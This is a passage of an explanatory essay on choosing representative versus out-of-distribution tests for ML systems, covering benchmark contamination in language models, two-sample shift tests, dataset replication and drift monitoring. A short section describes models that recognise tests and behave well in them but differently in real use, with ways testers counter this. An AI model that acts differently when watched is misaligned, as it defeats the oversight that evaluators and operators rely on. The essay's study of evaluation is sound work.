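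The argument holds only while the hospital's future patients resemble its past ones. A new treatment can lower the risk for everyone, and doctors who act on the model's warnings may prevent some of the readmissions it predicts. The hospital then needs new data from its own emergency department, and data from patients in another country would be a poor substitute.

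## Language models whose training data are unknown

A general-purpose language model has no obvious population comparable to a hospital's patients or the cells of a map. Its developer trains it on much of the public internet, often without disclosing exactly which parts, and people use it for almost anything. Outsiders therefore usually can't tell whether a test is i.i.d. or o.o.d.

Whether a test is representative is a separate question, and often an easier one. A transit agency with a chatbot in its app can find out what passengers ask, and those questions are its target, even if it knows nothing about how the model was trained. A law firm that uses the same model has a different target, and the developer's target might be all the requests it will receive next month, so no single score can be right for all three.

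### Is the assumption broken beyond repair?

The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* gives several reasons for calling the i.i.d. assumption "broken beyond repair" for generative AI. Nearly all its authors work at Kaggle, so they have a stake in the conclusion.

Proponents of out-of-distribution tests stress most that people expect a generative model to handle tasks it has never met. They therefore want every test item to be at least a small distance from every training example. Such a test measures how well a model handles unfamiliar requests rather than all the requests it will receive, much as a test of arithmetic might include only sums missing from the training set. This is sensible for someone who wants to measure intelligence, but it gives no reason to distrust a representative test of ordinary requests, many of which are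 familiar. And if a company keeps its training data secret, nobody outside it can check whether the test items are far enough from the training examples.

A chatbot's outputs depend on its earlier ones. If its first answer is confusing, the user's next message will probably be a complaint or a rephrased question. Messages within a conversation are therefore not independent, but separate conversations mostly are, so a tester can draw whole conversations at random and count each as one item. It is harder to test a new model on old conversations. The tester can't simply replay them, because the user's second message was a reply to the old model and may make no sense as a reply to the new one.

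Their last reason is that the space of possible texts is so vast that checking whether two distributions are equal is arguably meaningless. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to know whether a public benchmark matches the requests a product receives. It doesn't affect someone who draws test items at random from those requests, because the items then come from the same distribution. Hoeffding's bound still applies, since it depends on the number of test items and not on the number of possible inputs.

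The paper's practical advice is mostly about contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data. It proposes treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model over the internet. Every published benchmark would count as leaked under this rule, so the paper proposes replacing fixed benchmarks with new problems that many teams work on at the same time.

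However, new data don't prevent every kind of leak, and artificial data can introduce others. In one Kaggle contest, the organisers inserted artificial "alien" signals into real radio telescope recordings. They computed these signals at a lower numerical precision than the recordings. This changed the averages slightly, which was enough to reveal which recordings contained a signal. As with other shortcuts, a random split would not have revealed the problem.

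### When the model may have seen the test

Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, works out what a test can show if the model may have trained on every item in it. He describes a game in which a learner and an evaluator receive the same random sample of inputs with correct answers. The learner can use the sample and anything else available to build a model by any method. The evaluator sees only the model's answers to the items in the sample and must estimate the model's error rate on the whole distribution.

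Talwar proves that the evaluator can do this accurately if and only if most of the probability lies on a small number of items. Let $a_k$ be the probability that a random input falls outside the $k$ most common ones. Suppose the sample has $k$ items, and compare two models that answer all of them correctly. One is also right about every other input, and the other is wrong about every other input. The evaluator sees identical answers, so both models must get the same estimate. But their true error rates are 0 and at least $a_k$, since no $k$ items can cover more probability than the $k$ most common ones. The estimate must therefore be off by at least

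$$\frac{a_k}{2}$$

for one of the two models. If nearly every input is new, $a_k$ is close to 1 and the score is almost worthless in the worst case.

The proof in the other direction provides an evaluation method. If a few items account for most of the probability, a large sample will contain nearly all of them. The evaluator checks the model's answer to each, weights it by how often the item occurs and, to be safe, counts every other item as a failure. It doesn't matter whether the model has memorised these answers, because it will give them again when the same questions come up.

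This takes many more items than a fresh test. For a given precision, the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of common items, while the size of a fresh test doesn't depend on how many there are. More are needed because the sample gives only an approximate frequency for each item. Two questions may each occur ten times in it although people ask one of them more often, and in the worst case the model fails on exactly those questions whose frequency the sample understates.

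Taken literally, the condition excludes very little. Talwar notes that any distribution over a countable set of inputs satisfies it, and the set of all finite texts is countable. The important property is how fast $a_k$ falls. Talwar discusses a family of distributions in which the $i$-th most common item has a probability proportional to $1/i^{\theta}$, with $\theta$ above 1, and $a_k$ is at most about $1/k^{\theta-1}$. The 100 most common items cover 99% of the probability if $\theta$ is 2, but if $\theta$ is 1.1, covering 99% takes around $10^{20}$ items.

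Testing is easier when the inputs are single words. In a collection of 4.2 billion words from Reddit, 10,000 different words make up nearly 93% of the text, so Talwar suggests that a moderate number of words may be enough to evaluate a program that reads English aloud.

Talwar's main example is the transit chatbot. Passengers will often ask "How much is a monthly pass?", and this question may appear many times on the internet and in the training data. A developer worried about contamination might remove it from the test. Talwar argues that removing it would be counterproductive, because the chatbot has to answer questions like this.

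To put numbers on this, suppose that 1,000 questions make up 95% of what passengers ask and the other 5% are all different. The chatbot gets 2% of the common questions wrong and 30% of the rare ones. Its error rate for passengers is

$$0.95 \times 2\% + 0.05 \times 30\% = 3.4\%,$$

but a test without the common questions would give 30%. If the evaluator has only old test items, the common questions still show that the error rate lies between 1.9% and 6.9%, depending on the unknown error rate for rare ones. The calculation is the same as for the rangers' new camera.

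Longer conversations are a less favourable case, since people rarely repeat a whole conversation word for word. Talwar mentions a finding that more than 30% of real prompts to ChatGPT fall into one of 66 tasks, and suggests that inputs that never repeat may still form a few clusters. But a model could have memorised one item in a cluster and fail on the rest. Clusters help only if the model does about equally well on every item within a cluster, and old test items can't show whether it does.

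### What further questions to the model add

If the evaluator can get fresh inputs with correct answers, the ordinary guarantee applies again. But correct answers are often hard to obtain, so Talwar also considers an evaluator who has only fresh inputs and can query the model on them. This can be enough if the evaluator knows the form of the correct rule.

Suppose a model has to calculate the price of any number of tickets. The evaluator knows that every ticket costs the same, but not how much, and has an old list of correct prices that the model may have memorised. To check the model's price for 37 tickets, the evaluator asks it for the prices of 50 tickets and 13 tickets and subtracts the second from the first. If the model has memorised the price of 37 tickets but uses the wrong fare for other numbers, its direct answer will be correct and the subtraction will give a different price. Computer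 scientists call this method of calculating an answer from a program's other answers a self-corrector.

Let $f(x)$ be the model's direct answer and $g(x)$ the answer worked out from other questions. Then

$$R(f) \le R(g) + D(f, g),$$

where $D(f,g)$ is the share of inputs on which the two answers differ. The evaluator estimates $D(f,g)$ from fresh inputs, which needs no correct answers. The old list is enough for $R(g)$, because $g$ follows a rule of the known form. If the list is long enough, such a rule can't be right about all the listed prices and wrong about most others.

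Both parts are necessary. A model that had memorised the prices could pass a comparison with the old list, and a model that consistently uses the wrong fare could pass a check that its new answers are consistent with one another.

Talwar gives self-correctors for a few simple kinds of mathematical function, under conditions on how the inputs are distributed. Answering a passenger's complaint well is not a function of any of these kinds. Talwar notes that a common check on language models, shuffling the options in multiple-choice questions, is somewhat similar in spirit. It can show that a model has memorised "B" as the answer, but not that it has memorised the words of option B.

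### New problems that match the old ones

Talwar's negative result assumes the worst possible learner, which he acknowledges is "very adversarial". To find out how far real models rely on having seen a test, researchers need new items that resemble the old ones as closely as possible. Apart from chance, the difference between the two scores has two parts:

$$\text{old score} - \text{new score} = \text{gain from exposure} + \text{effect of shift}.$$

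If the new items come from the same distribution as the old ones, the second part is zero. If they come from a slightly different distribution, we can estimate the second part by testing people, or models that can't have seen the old test, on both sets of items.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, applied this to GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI had released in 2021. They had people write new problems without help from language models, matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K, and kept 1,205 problems, which they called GSM1k.

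They then checked whether the new problems matched GSM8K. Given four GSM8K problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 new ones, so the new problems were probably no harder. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8K came out also did about equally well on both sets, but this is weak evidence because models that old fail on most such problems. The researchers warn that the two sets are "not identically distributed".

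The largest drops on the new problems were about 8 percentage points. For a model with 80% accuracy, chance alone can produce a difference of about 3 points, so chance doesn't explain the largest drops. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, which is far from Talwar's worst case.

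A drop in accuracy on new problems does not show that the original test items were in the training data. Zhang and colleagues calculated the probability each model gave to the text of the GSM8K test, assuming that models give a higher probability to text they were trained on. Across models, this probability had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the drop. One of the models with the largest drops gave the text a relatively low probability. The Llemma models, whose training data are public and contain a few GSM8K problems, showed hardly any drop. Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark indirectly, by training on similar problems or by choosing the version that scores best.

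The researchers kept GSM1k private, but to test commercial models they had to send the problems to companies' servers. By the Kaggle paper's standard, this first use leaked the dataset. The researchers had set aside a few extra problems in case of a leak, and they promised to publish everything by June 2025. GSM1k could be in the training data of any model trained after publication, just as GSM8K could.

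### New numbers in the old problems

Another way to get new items is to change the names and numbers in old ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, to make 50 test sets of 100 problems. It also introduced harder versions with extra clauses, and versions with an irrelevant clause. In one of the latter, Oliver picks kiwis on three days and five of the kiwis are "a bit smaller than average", and several models subtracted those five from the total.

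The table gives the accuracy of four of their 25 models in per cent:

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Only the difference between the first two columns of scores is relevant to contamination. The last two columns cover different populations of problems, and even a model that had never seen GSM8K might do worse on those.

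Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the drops from the first column to the second were larger than chance would explain, and found that nearly all were. Their test treated the score on the original problems as exact. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected that this score also comes from a sample, a point they develop in their ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

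If the original problems were just one more set from the same templates, a model's score on them should fall within the usual spread of its scores on the 50 generated sets. For Gemma2-9b-it, those scores have a standard deviation of 3.0 points, so the 7.9-point drop from the original problems to the generated sets is 2.6 standard deviations, which would rarely happen by chance. The drop is about 1.8 standard deviations for Phi-3.5-mini and o1-preview, which is only suggestive, and practically zero for GPT-4o.

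Many of the other models also did better on the original problems than on the generated ones. But they were all tested on the same 100 original problems, so if those were slightly easier, every model would seem to have been contaminated. The generated problems did have slightly larger answers. This probably matters little, since the two models tested on addition could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly.

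All these models are now old, and later results are mixed. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reports that every model tested lost accuracy on GSM-Symbolic, but it wrongly describes GSM1k as GSM8K's own test set, so its figures need some caution. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the original experiment and found that the new names and numbers had a significant effect on 40% of the models tested. Its scores differed from the 2024 ones by up to 27 points, probably because some of the models available online had changed since then. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested seven kinds of change, at several strengths, on the same 100 problems. Only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, had its accuracy collapse when the problems contained irrelevant information, and the stronger models mostly coped with changes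 of format and wording.

### Samples of real use

New school problems help to detect contamination, but few people use a language model mainly to solve them. A chatbot's operator can run a representative test most directly by taking a random sample of the chatbot's own conversations and having people or a reliable program judge the answers. Contamination is not a problem for this test, for the same reason as with the monthly pass. But the conversations have to be recent. If the fare went up last week, an answer that the model learned from the internet may be wrong, and last year's conversations, judged against last year's answers, won't reveal it.

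Outsiders can't usually sample a company's conversations, but they can use public substitutes. Visitors to the website LM Arena enter their own prompts, see the answers of two models and vote for the better one. This constantly supplies new test items, but they represent LM Arena's visitors, and the Kaggle paper warns that the results depend on who takes part. The Konwinski Prize, a programming contest, freezes the submitted models for three months and then tests them on software problems reported in the meantime. The models therefore can't have been trained on the exact test items. The items come from real work, but only on the kinds of project that the organisers include.

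To test a new model before release, a developer needs new conversations, because it can't replay the old ones. It can recruit people to hold them or have another program play the user. That program is a generator, and the developer still has to find out how much its conversations resemble those of real users.

### When the user makes the decision

A medical study shows how much difference the user can make. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reanalysed a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues. Language models identified the right condition 95% of the time when given a complete description of a case in a single message. People who used the models for help identified it 34% of the time, no better than people without a language model.

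Raman and colleagues broke the fall into steps by changing one condition at a time:

| What the figure measures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model's answer to a doctor's full description | 95% |
| Model's answer to a user's own description in one message | 83% |
| Model's answer after a conversation with the user | 64% |
| Result in the trial, where users decided | 34% |

The researchers attribute the first two steps, a loss of 31 points, to "task assumptions", which concern the conversations themselves. A better benchmark could close this part of the gap by using real users' messages and whole conversations. They attribute the remaining 30 points to "outcome assumptions", such as the assumption that people follow the model's advice. Testing these requires data on what people do after the conversations.

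In the notation used for the guarantee, the first two steps change the distribution of the inputs, and the last changes the penalty $\ell$. A random sample of real conversations would have put the model's accuracy at 64%. That figure correctly measures the model's diagnoses, but a health service that wants to know whether patients reach the right conclusion would need a different measure.

The breakdown is rough, because changing the conditions in a different order could change the shares assigned to the first two steps. The last 30 points are the remainder, so they could include effects that nobody has identified. Raman and colleagues offer the figures only as an illustration from one trial. They recommend testing first on a benchmark, then on real conversations, and finally in studies of what users decide, with a randomised trial where the stakes justify it.

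### Forecasting rare behaviour

An average over typical conversations also gives little information about behaviour that would be serious even if it happened once. By the rule of three, 1,000 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, and a widely used model may receive millions of requests.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones and colleagues, describes a way to use a small test to forecast unwanted behaviour that may be too rare to appear in it. A language model can give different answers to the same request, so each request has some probability of producing the behaviour. Even if the behaviour never occurs in the test, some requests have a higher probability of producing it than others. The method uses the ten highest probabilities found in the test to estimate how the highest one will grow with the number of requests.

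Let $p_n$ be the highest probability one would expect among $n$ requests. The method assumes a power law,

$$-\ln p_n = C\,n^{-b},$$

and fits $C$ and $b$ to the ten highest values. As an invented example, suppose that the highest probability among 1,000 requests is about 1 in 22,000, so that $-\ln p_n$ is 10, and that the fit shows this number shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in requests. For a million requests it would be about 3, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 19. A behaviour that the test would hardly ever have produced could then be quite likely in response to at least one request in actual use.

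The forecast goes far beyond the test, so it needs an assumption that the 3/n rule does not need. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect such a tail in many cases but not all. Because the fit depends on only ten values, it is also sensitive to which requests happened to be in the test. The requests must still be a random sample from the target. If users discover a new way to provoke the behaviour next month, a power law fitted to this month's requests does not account for it.

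### Models that can tell a test from real use

Test questions drawn at random from real conversations match the questions users ask, but a model's input can also include instructions from the operator, the date, files and the responses of other software. In a test, some of these may be missing or look artificial. A model that can distinguish tests from real use could behave well in tests and differently in use.

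The test and the target are then different distributions, even though they contain the same questions. This was also true of the date-stamped photographs, but a classifier could ignore the stamp, while this model's behaviour depends on whether it is in a test. Adding more test items only gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests.

Testers can try to remove the differences between the test and real use by running the test inside the real product, with the same instructions and software. They can also judge a random sample of real conversations afterwards, so there is no separate test for the model to recognise. It is not acceptable to wait for seriously harmful actions to happen in real use, so testers have to rely on simulations for these and need separate evidence that the model behaves in them as it would in real use.

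## How to decide which test a case needs

A tester can work out most of what determines the choice between an i.i.d. and an o.o.d. test before running either. Six questions are enough, and their order matters because answering the later ones requires knowing the target population.

### What is the target population?

The answer should name the inputs, the period and the weight of each input. For example, "every bottle that passes this camera in the coming year, counted once" is precise enough to sample from, while "bottles" leaves open whether bottles in other factories count.

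The choice of weights can decide whether a test is valid. Nickel's objection to random splits of recommender data depends on weighting every user-item pair equally. If an operator only wants to predict more ratings like those already recorded, a random split represents that target fairly well, as long as the ratings being recorded don't change much.

### Did the test items come from it at random?

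Which test a case needs depends on who controlled the data collection. Nickel calls collection active if researchers draw the examples from the target distribution themselves, and passive if they take whatever a social system produces. A test on a large enough actively collected sample is representative.

Nickel's case against passive data is a proof about social systems where a few popular items attract most of the data and most items attract hardly any. Modest assumptions then rule out too few possibilities for any estimate of the error on the vast majority of the system to be reliable, even one that reweights the examples. Fixing this by collecting more data in the same way is prohibitively inefficient.

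Testers often have a labelled test set of uncertain origin and fresh, unlabelled inputs from the target. They can check whether the two match by training a classifier to tell them apart.

### Telling test inputs from target inputs

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) sets out the procedure. The tester takes the same number of inputs from each source, labels them by source, shuffles them, trains a classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the two distributions are the same, the classifier can do no better than chance on average, and its accuracy on $m$ held-out inputs varies around 50% with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{m})$. For 1,000 held-out inputs this is 1.6 percentage points, so chance alone produces an accuracy above 52.6% only about one time in twenty.

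The accuracy also gives information about the size of the mismatch. Let $P$ be the distribution of the test inputs, $Q$ that of the target inputs, and $A$ the set of inputs that the classifier assigns to the target. Its expected accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}Q(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - P(A)\right) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(Q(A) - P(A)\right) \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{TV}(P, Q).$$

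Ignoring sampling error, an accuracy of 60% therefore means that the total variation distance is at least 0.2. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) similarly uses classifier accuracy to measure the shift between road conditions in tests of self-driving cars.

The inequality gives only a lower limit on the distance, so accuracy near 50% doesn't prove a match. A better classifier might have found a difference. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) shows formally that a poor classifier makes real differences easier to miss but doesn't make false alarms more common. *Conformal C2ST* (2025) describes a variant that loses less of its power when the classifier is weak. In experiments with blurred, swirled and noisy images, it detected the changes more often than the alternatives.

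Even the best possible classifier can miss a shift that matters. The rangers' new camera supplied 2% of the photographs in use, so no classifier could tell the two collections apart with more than 51% accuracy. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a test with 1,000 held-out photographs would detect this difference about 16% of the time. Detecting it 95% of the time would take about 27,000 held-out photographs. The rangers could instead look up which camera took each picture.

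High accuracy, on the other hand, doesn't show that the test score is wrong, since the difference may be something harmless, such as a date stamp.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared this check with other two-sample tests. Such tests reduce the difference between two samples to a number and ask how often chance alone would make it that large. The researchers altered images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 in ten ways, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing some of the images in one class. They then counted how often each method detected the change. The best method overall used an ordinary image classifier. It compared the probabilities that this classifier gave to each class on the old and the new images, one class at a time. The table gives detection rates in per cent:

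| Target images | Class probabilities, small shifts | Class probabilities, large shifts | Class probabilities, all shifts | Classifier trained to tell the sources apart, all shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 82 | 47 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 96 | 70 | 51 |
| 10,000 | 54 | 100 | 79 | 67 |

Small shifts thus went undetected nearly half the time even with 10,000 images.

The tests also found an unintended difference in MNIST's official split, which people usually assume to be i.i.d. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set, but this didn't reduce accuracy. In another experiment, the training photographs showed objects from one side and the new photographs showed them from the other. The tests detected this shift too, and again accuracy didn't suffer. To judge whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the inputs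 that the classifier most confidently assigns to the target and checking how well the model does on them.

All these checks compare inputs, so they can't detect a change in the correct answers. In Cho's COVID-19 example, only new diagnoses would reveal the shift.

One remedy is to include the label in the comparison. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) did this with a table of 137.5 million rows from the Turkish online retailer Trendyol, adding artificial labels that could be altered in known ways. Tests that look at one column at a time can't detect a change in how columns are related, so the paper concentrated on tests that use several columns together. The best of these flagged 80.4% of the altered stretches of data and 3.2% of the unaltered ones when the changes were strong, but it was unreliable when they affected fewer than 0.6% of the labels. Another common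 test flagged every stretch, altered or not, because some columns worked like serial numbers.

The label column often contains the model's own predictions, because the correct answers arrive late or never. A fixed model gives the same answer to the same input, so a column of its predictions can't show that the correct answer has changed.

Mapmakers have used the classifier check to choose between random and spatial cross-validation. Wang, Khodadadzadeh and Zurita-Milla (2024), in *On the use of adversarial validation for quantifying dissimilarity*, trained a random forest to tell sampled places from random places on the map by their environmental conditions. They converted its AUROC to a dissimilarity score, from 0% at an AUROC of 0.5 to 100% at an AUROC of 1. They did this for an artificial map of species and the Amazon biomass map, varying the number of subregions that contained samples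 from one to all 100.

Below a dissimilarity of about 30%, random cross-validation gave the most accurate estimates. Between 50% and 80%, no method was satisfactory. From 80% to 90%, the researchers' own spatial method did best, and above 90% every method overestimated accuracy. The thresholds differed somewhat between the two maps, so they are only a rough guide.

### Drawing a second sample

If the old test set doesn't match the target, or too many people have reused it, the obvious remedy is to draw a new one, but this can be surprisingly hard for natural data.

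Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to rebuild the ImageNet test set. They took photographs from Flickr, as the original team had, and from a similar upload period. They hired annotators through the same online service, gave them similar instructions and selected 10,000 images. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new set, and chance could explain at most about one point of the drop. The models' ranking hardly changed, and the better models lost slightly less. Overfitting to the old test set would normally produce the opposite pattern, because later models had had more opportunity to adapt to it.

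The researchers suspected the way they had selected the images. For each image they had recorded the share of annotators who agreed that it showed the named object, which averaged 71% for the original test images. They built three test sets from the same pool of photographs:

| How they chose the new images | Average agreement | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original images' agreement | 73% | −11.8 points |
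| At random from images with at least 70% agreement | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The images with the highest agreement | 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers had checked the labels in all three sets by hand, but the choice of rule still changed the average score by about 14 points, roughly the difference between the best and worst modern networks in the study.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Only about ten annotators had judged each image, so the measured agreement was noisy. The Flickr pool contained many unclear photographs, while the original ImageNet team had already removed most of theirs. If a photograph from each source gets eight votes out of ten, the one from Flickr is more likely to be an unclear picture that scored high by chance.

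They illustrate the effect with a simple model in which the true agreement follows a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha + 1$ and $\beta$ for ImageNet, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for Flickr. If researchers match images on $n$ votes each, the new set has the distribution

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}.$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 2$, the weight on the unfiltered Flickr distribution is 29% after ten votes and 9% after 40. It stays above zero for any finite number of votes.

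Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 people judge each image. Average agreement was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones meant to match them. After they corrected for the bias, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The remainder could come from some other shift or from overfitting to the old test set. Most of the apparent failure to generalize therefore came from an unintended bias in how the new images were selected.

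Some reconstructions go better. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes a new test set for SQuAD, built from Wikipedia like the original. Results on it showed no sign that years of reuse had inflated the original scores, but accuracy fell a good deal on questions about text from other sources.

With a generator, this work is unnecessary because new seeds give a second sample from exactly the same distribution. If both samples contain 10,000 items, a model's two scores will usually differ by less than 1.4 percentage points. People who collect natural data can get the same benefit by randomly splitting a larger collection at the start and keeping one part hidden. Recht and colleagues knew of no such hidden part for ImageNet or CIFAR-10.

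### Will the population change during use?

If the change is foreseeable, the tester can imitate it. For example, a factory that is about to buy new lamps can photograph bottles under the new lamps and use the pictures as an o.o.d. test set. If nobody can foresee the change, no test before release can show how well the model will work after it, so the operator has to monitor the system in use.

An ordinary two-sample test repeated every day at the usual 5% level would raise about 18 false alarms a year on data whose distribution never changed. Sequential tests instead limit the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm. They test whether the data are exchangeable, an assumption that *Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) paraphrases as "the future looks like the past".

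A common type of monitor is the conformal test martingale, which *WATCH* (2025) develops further for monitoring AI systems. It works like a series of bets. The monitor scores how strange each new input is and calculates $p$, the share of inputs so far that are at least as strange. If the data are exchangeable, $p$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The monitor starts with one unit of play money and might multiply it by 1.5 whenever $p$ is below 0.5 and by 0.5 otherwise, which is a fair bet as long as the data remain exchangeable. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning one unit into 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, so an operator who accepts that risk of a false alarm sets the alarm at 1,000 units.

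Now suppose that 80% of the inputs have a $p$ below 0.5 from the first day. The money typically grows by a factor of

$$1.5^{0.8} \times 0.5^{0.2} \approx 1.20$$

with each input and passes 1,000 after about 37 inputs.

A later change is harder to detect with this simple bet. Before the change, each input typically multiplies the monitor's money by 0.87, so after 100 inputs it has almost none left to bet with. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) includes a version that mixes bets restarted at different times.

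The strange inputs also enter the pool against which the monitor judges later ones, so after a while such inputs no longer look strange. Recent methods therefore compare every input with a fixed reference set, as *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) explains. The successive ranks are then no longer independent, because they all depend on the same set. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) solves this by calculating the exact probability of each possible next rank, given the earlier ones, and betting against those probabilities.

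An alarm shows only that the scores aren't exchangeable, which can happen without any change in the population. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines monitors whose scores come from a model's forecast errors. If each forecast covers a week and a new one appears every day, consecutive forecasts share six days, so their errors tend to be similar. The problem can get worse if the model keeps adapting to the same data.

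The absence of an alarm doesn't guarantee that the model is safe either. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proves that its own method has little power to detect some shifts that make a model worse. An operator who can afford it should therefore also draw a few hundred recent inputs at random every month and get correct answers for them. This small representative test can detect changed labels as well as changed inputs.

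### Does anyone choose inputs to make the system fail?

A random sample estimates how often a system fails on average, but an attacker needs only one failure that can be repeated. Suppose that a spam filter lets through 0.1% of a random sample of last month's spam. A spammer writes 1,000 variants of a message and sends each to an account of their own. If each variant has the same 0.1% chance, the probability that at least one gets through is

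$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

The spammer can then send that variant to a million people. The 0.1% was correct for last month's spam, but the filter fails on this entire campaign.

A deliberate search also found errors that random tests had missed in the network that classified points on two spheres. If a system has adversaries, testers have to search for failures deliberately, with the knowledge and access that a real attacker would have. They should report how much effort each failure took to find. Two-sample tests are no substitute for this search, and Rabanser and colleagues say they don't offer theirs as a defence against worst-case attacks.

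A system can also change its own future inputs without any adversary. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants the loan. A random split of its records therefore tests a new model on people the old model accepted, but the new model will have to judge everyone who applies. Recommender systems have the same problem.

Such an operator can make a small share of its decisions at random. A shop could show each customer a few random products, which turns passive collection into active collection for those products. A bank could approve a few random applications that its model would refuse, if it can bear the losses. To find out how the new system changes people's behaviour, the operator can first release it to a random group of users and compare them with the rest.

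### Are failures too rare and costly for a sample to bound?

If the tester can't run enough trials for the rule of three to give an acceptable limit on the failure rate, random sampling alone can't justify releasing the system, and some tests have to focus on the conditions most likely to cause failures.

The results can still support a claim about the target population if the tester knows how common those conditions are. Imagine a program that reads railway signals, one in 10,000 of which appears in thick fog. A random sample of 100,000 signals would contain about ten of these. If the tester instead collects 3,000 signals in thick fog and the program reads them all correctly, its failure rate in fog is below about one in 1,000. Fog then adds at most

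$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

to the overall failure rate. This doesn't cover the other conditions, including any that the tester hasn't thought of.

### Is the claim about performance or an ability?

A representative test is enough to support a claim about performance on the target population. A claim that the system *can* do something must be tested on a random sample of the inputs that the ability covers, such as the SCAN commands that combine "jump" with other words. This sample is often o.o.d. relative to the training data. No score is enough by itself to support a claim about mechanism.

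### Four cases

O.o.d. tests are unnecessary if the tester has a large enough random sample from a stable target, nobody attacks the system, the system doesn't affect its own inputs, the sample can bound the failures that matter, and the claim is only about performance. A different answer to any of these questions calls for a test aimed at that particular problem, and this is often an o.o.d. test. The table applies the questions to four systems, each with a claim about performance:

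| | Puzzle-solving model, tested on a generator | Machine that rejects damaged bottles in one factory | Spam filter | Diagnostic model moved to a new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | Puzzles from this code with these settings | Bottles on this belt over the next year | Next month's mail | The new hospital's patients |
| Random sample available? | Yes, with new seeds | Yes, of current bottles | Only of past mail | Not in the old hospital's data |
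| Change during use? | Only if someone edits the code | Slow, as lamps age and suppliers change | Constant | Occasional, with new scanners and treatments |
| Adversaries or feedback? | Neither | Neither | Adversaries | Feedback, if doctors act on the results |
| Rare, costly failures? | No | Glass splinters inside a bottle | Lost urgent messages | Missed dangerous diseases |
| Tests needed | Fresh i.i.d. test | Representative test, planted splinters, monitoring | Recent mail, deliberate attacks, monitoring | Representative test in the new hospital, monitoring |

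Only the puzzle-solving model needs no o.o.d. test, as long as its developer makes no claim about reasoning in general. The factory can nearly do without one too. Its tester should pick bottles from many days and all suppliers, because 2,000 bottles from one Monday morning would form a single cluster. Planting bottles with splinters on the belt is an o.o.d. test, because it makes splinters far more common than usual.

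The spam filter's score on a random sample of recent mail is still useful, since much of next week's spam will resemble this week's. But we can't tell from it how long the filter will keep working once spammers start to adapt.

Miller notes that systems for detecting pneumonia and sepsis have failed dramatically when hospitals used them on patients unlike those in the training data. To test the diagnostic model, the new hospital needs a sample of its own patients with confirmed diagnoses, which is o.o.d. relative to the training data and representative of the target. With 400 random patients and an error rate of 10%, the margin of error is about three percentage points. But if only 2% of patients have the disease, the sample will contain about eight cases, far too few to estimate how often the model misses the disease. The hospital can instead draw 200 patients with the disease and 200 without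 it from its records, measure the error rate in each group, and weight the two rates by 2% and 98% to get the overall rate.
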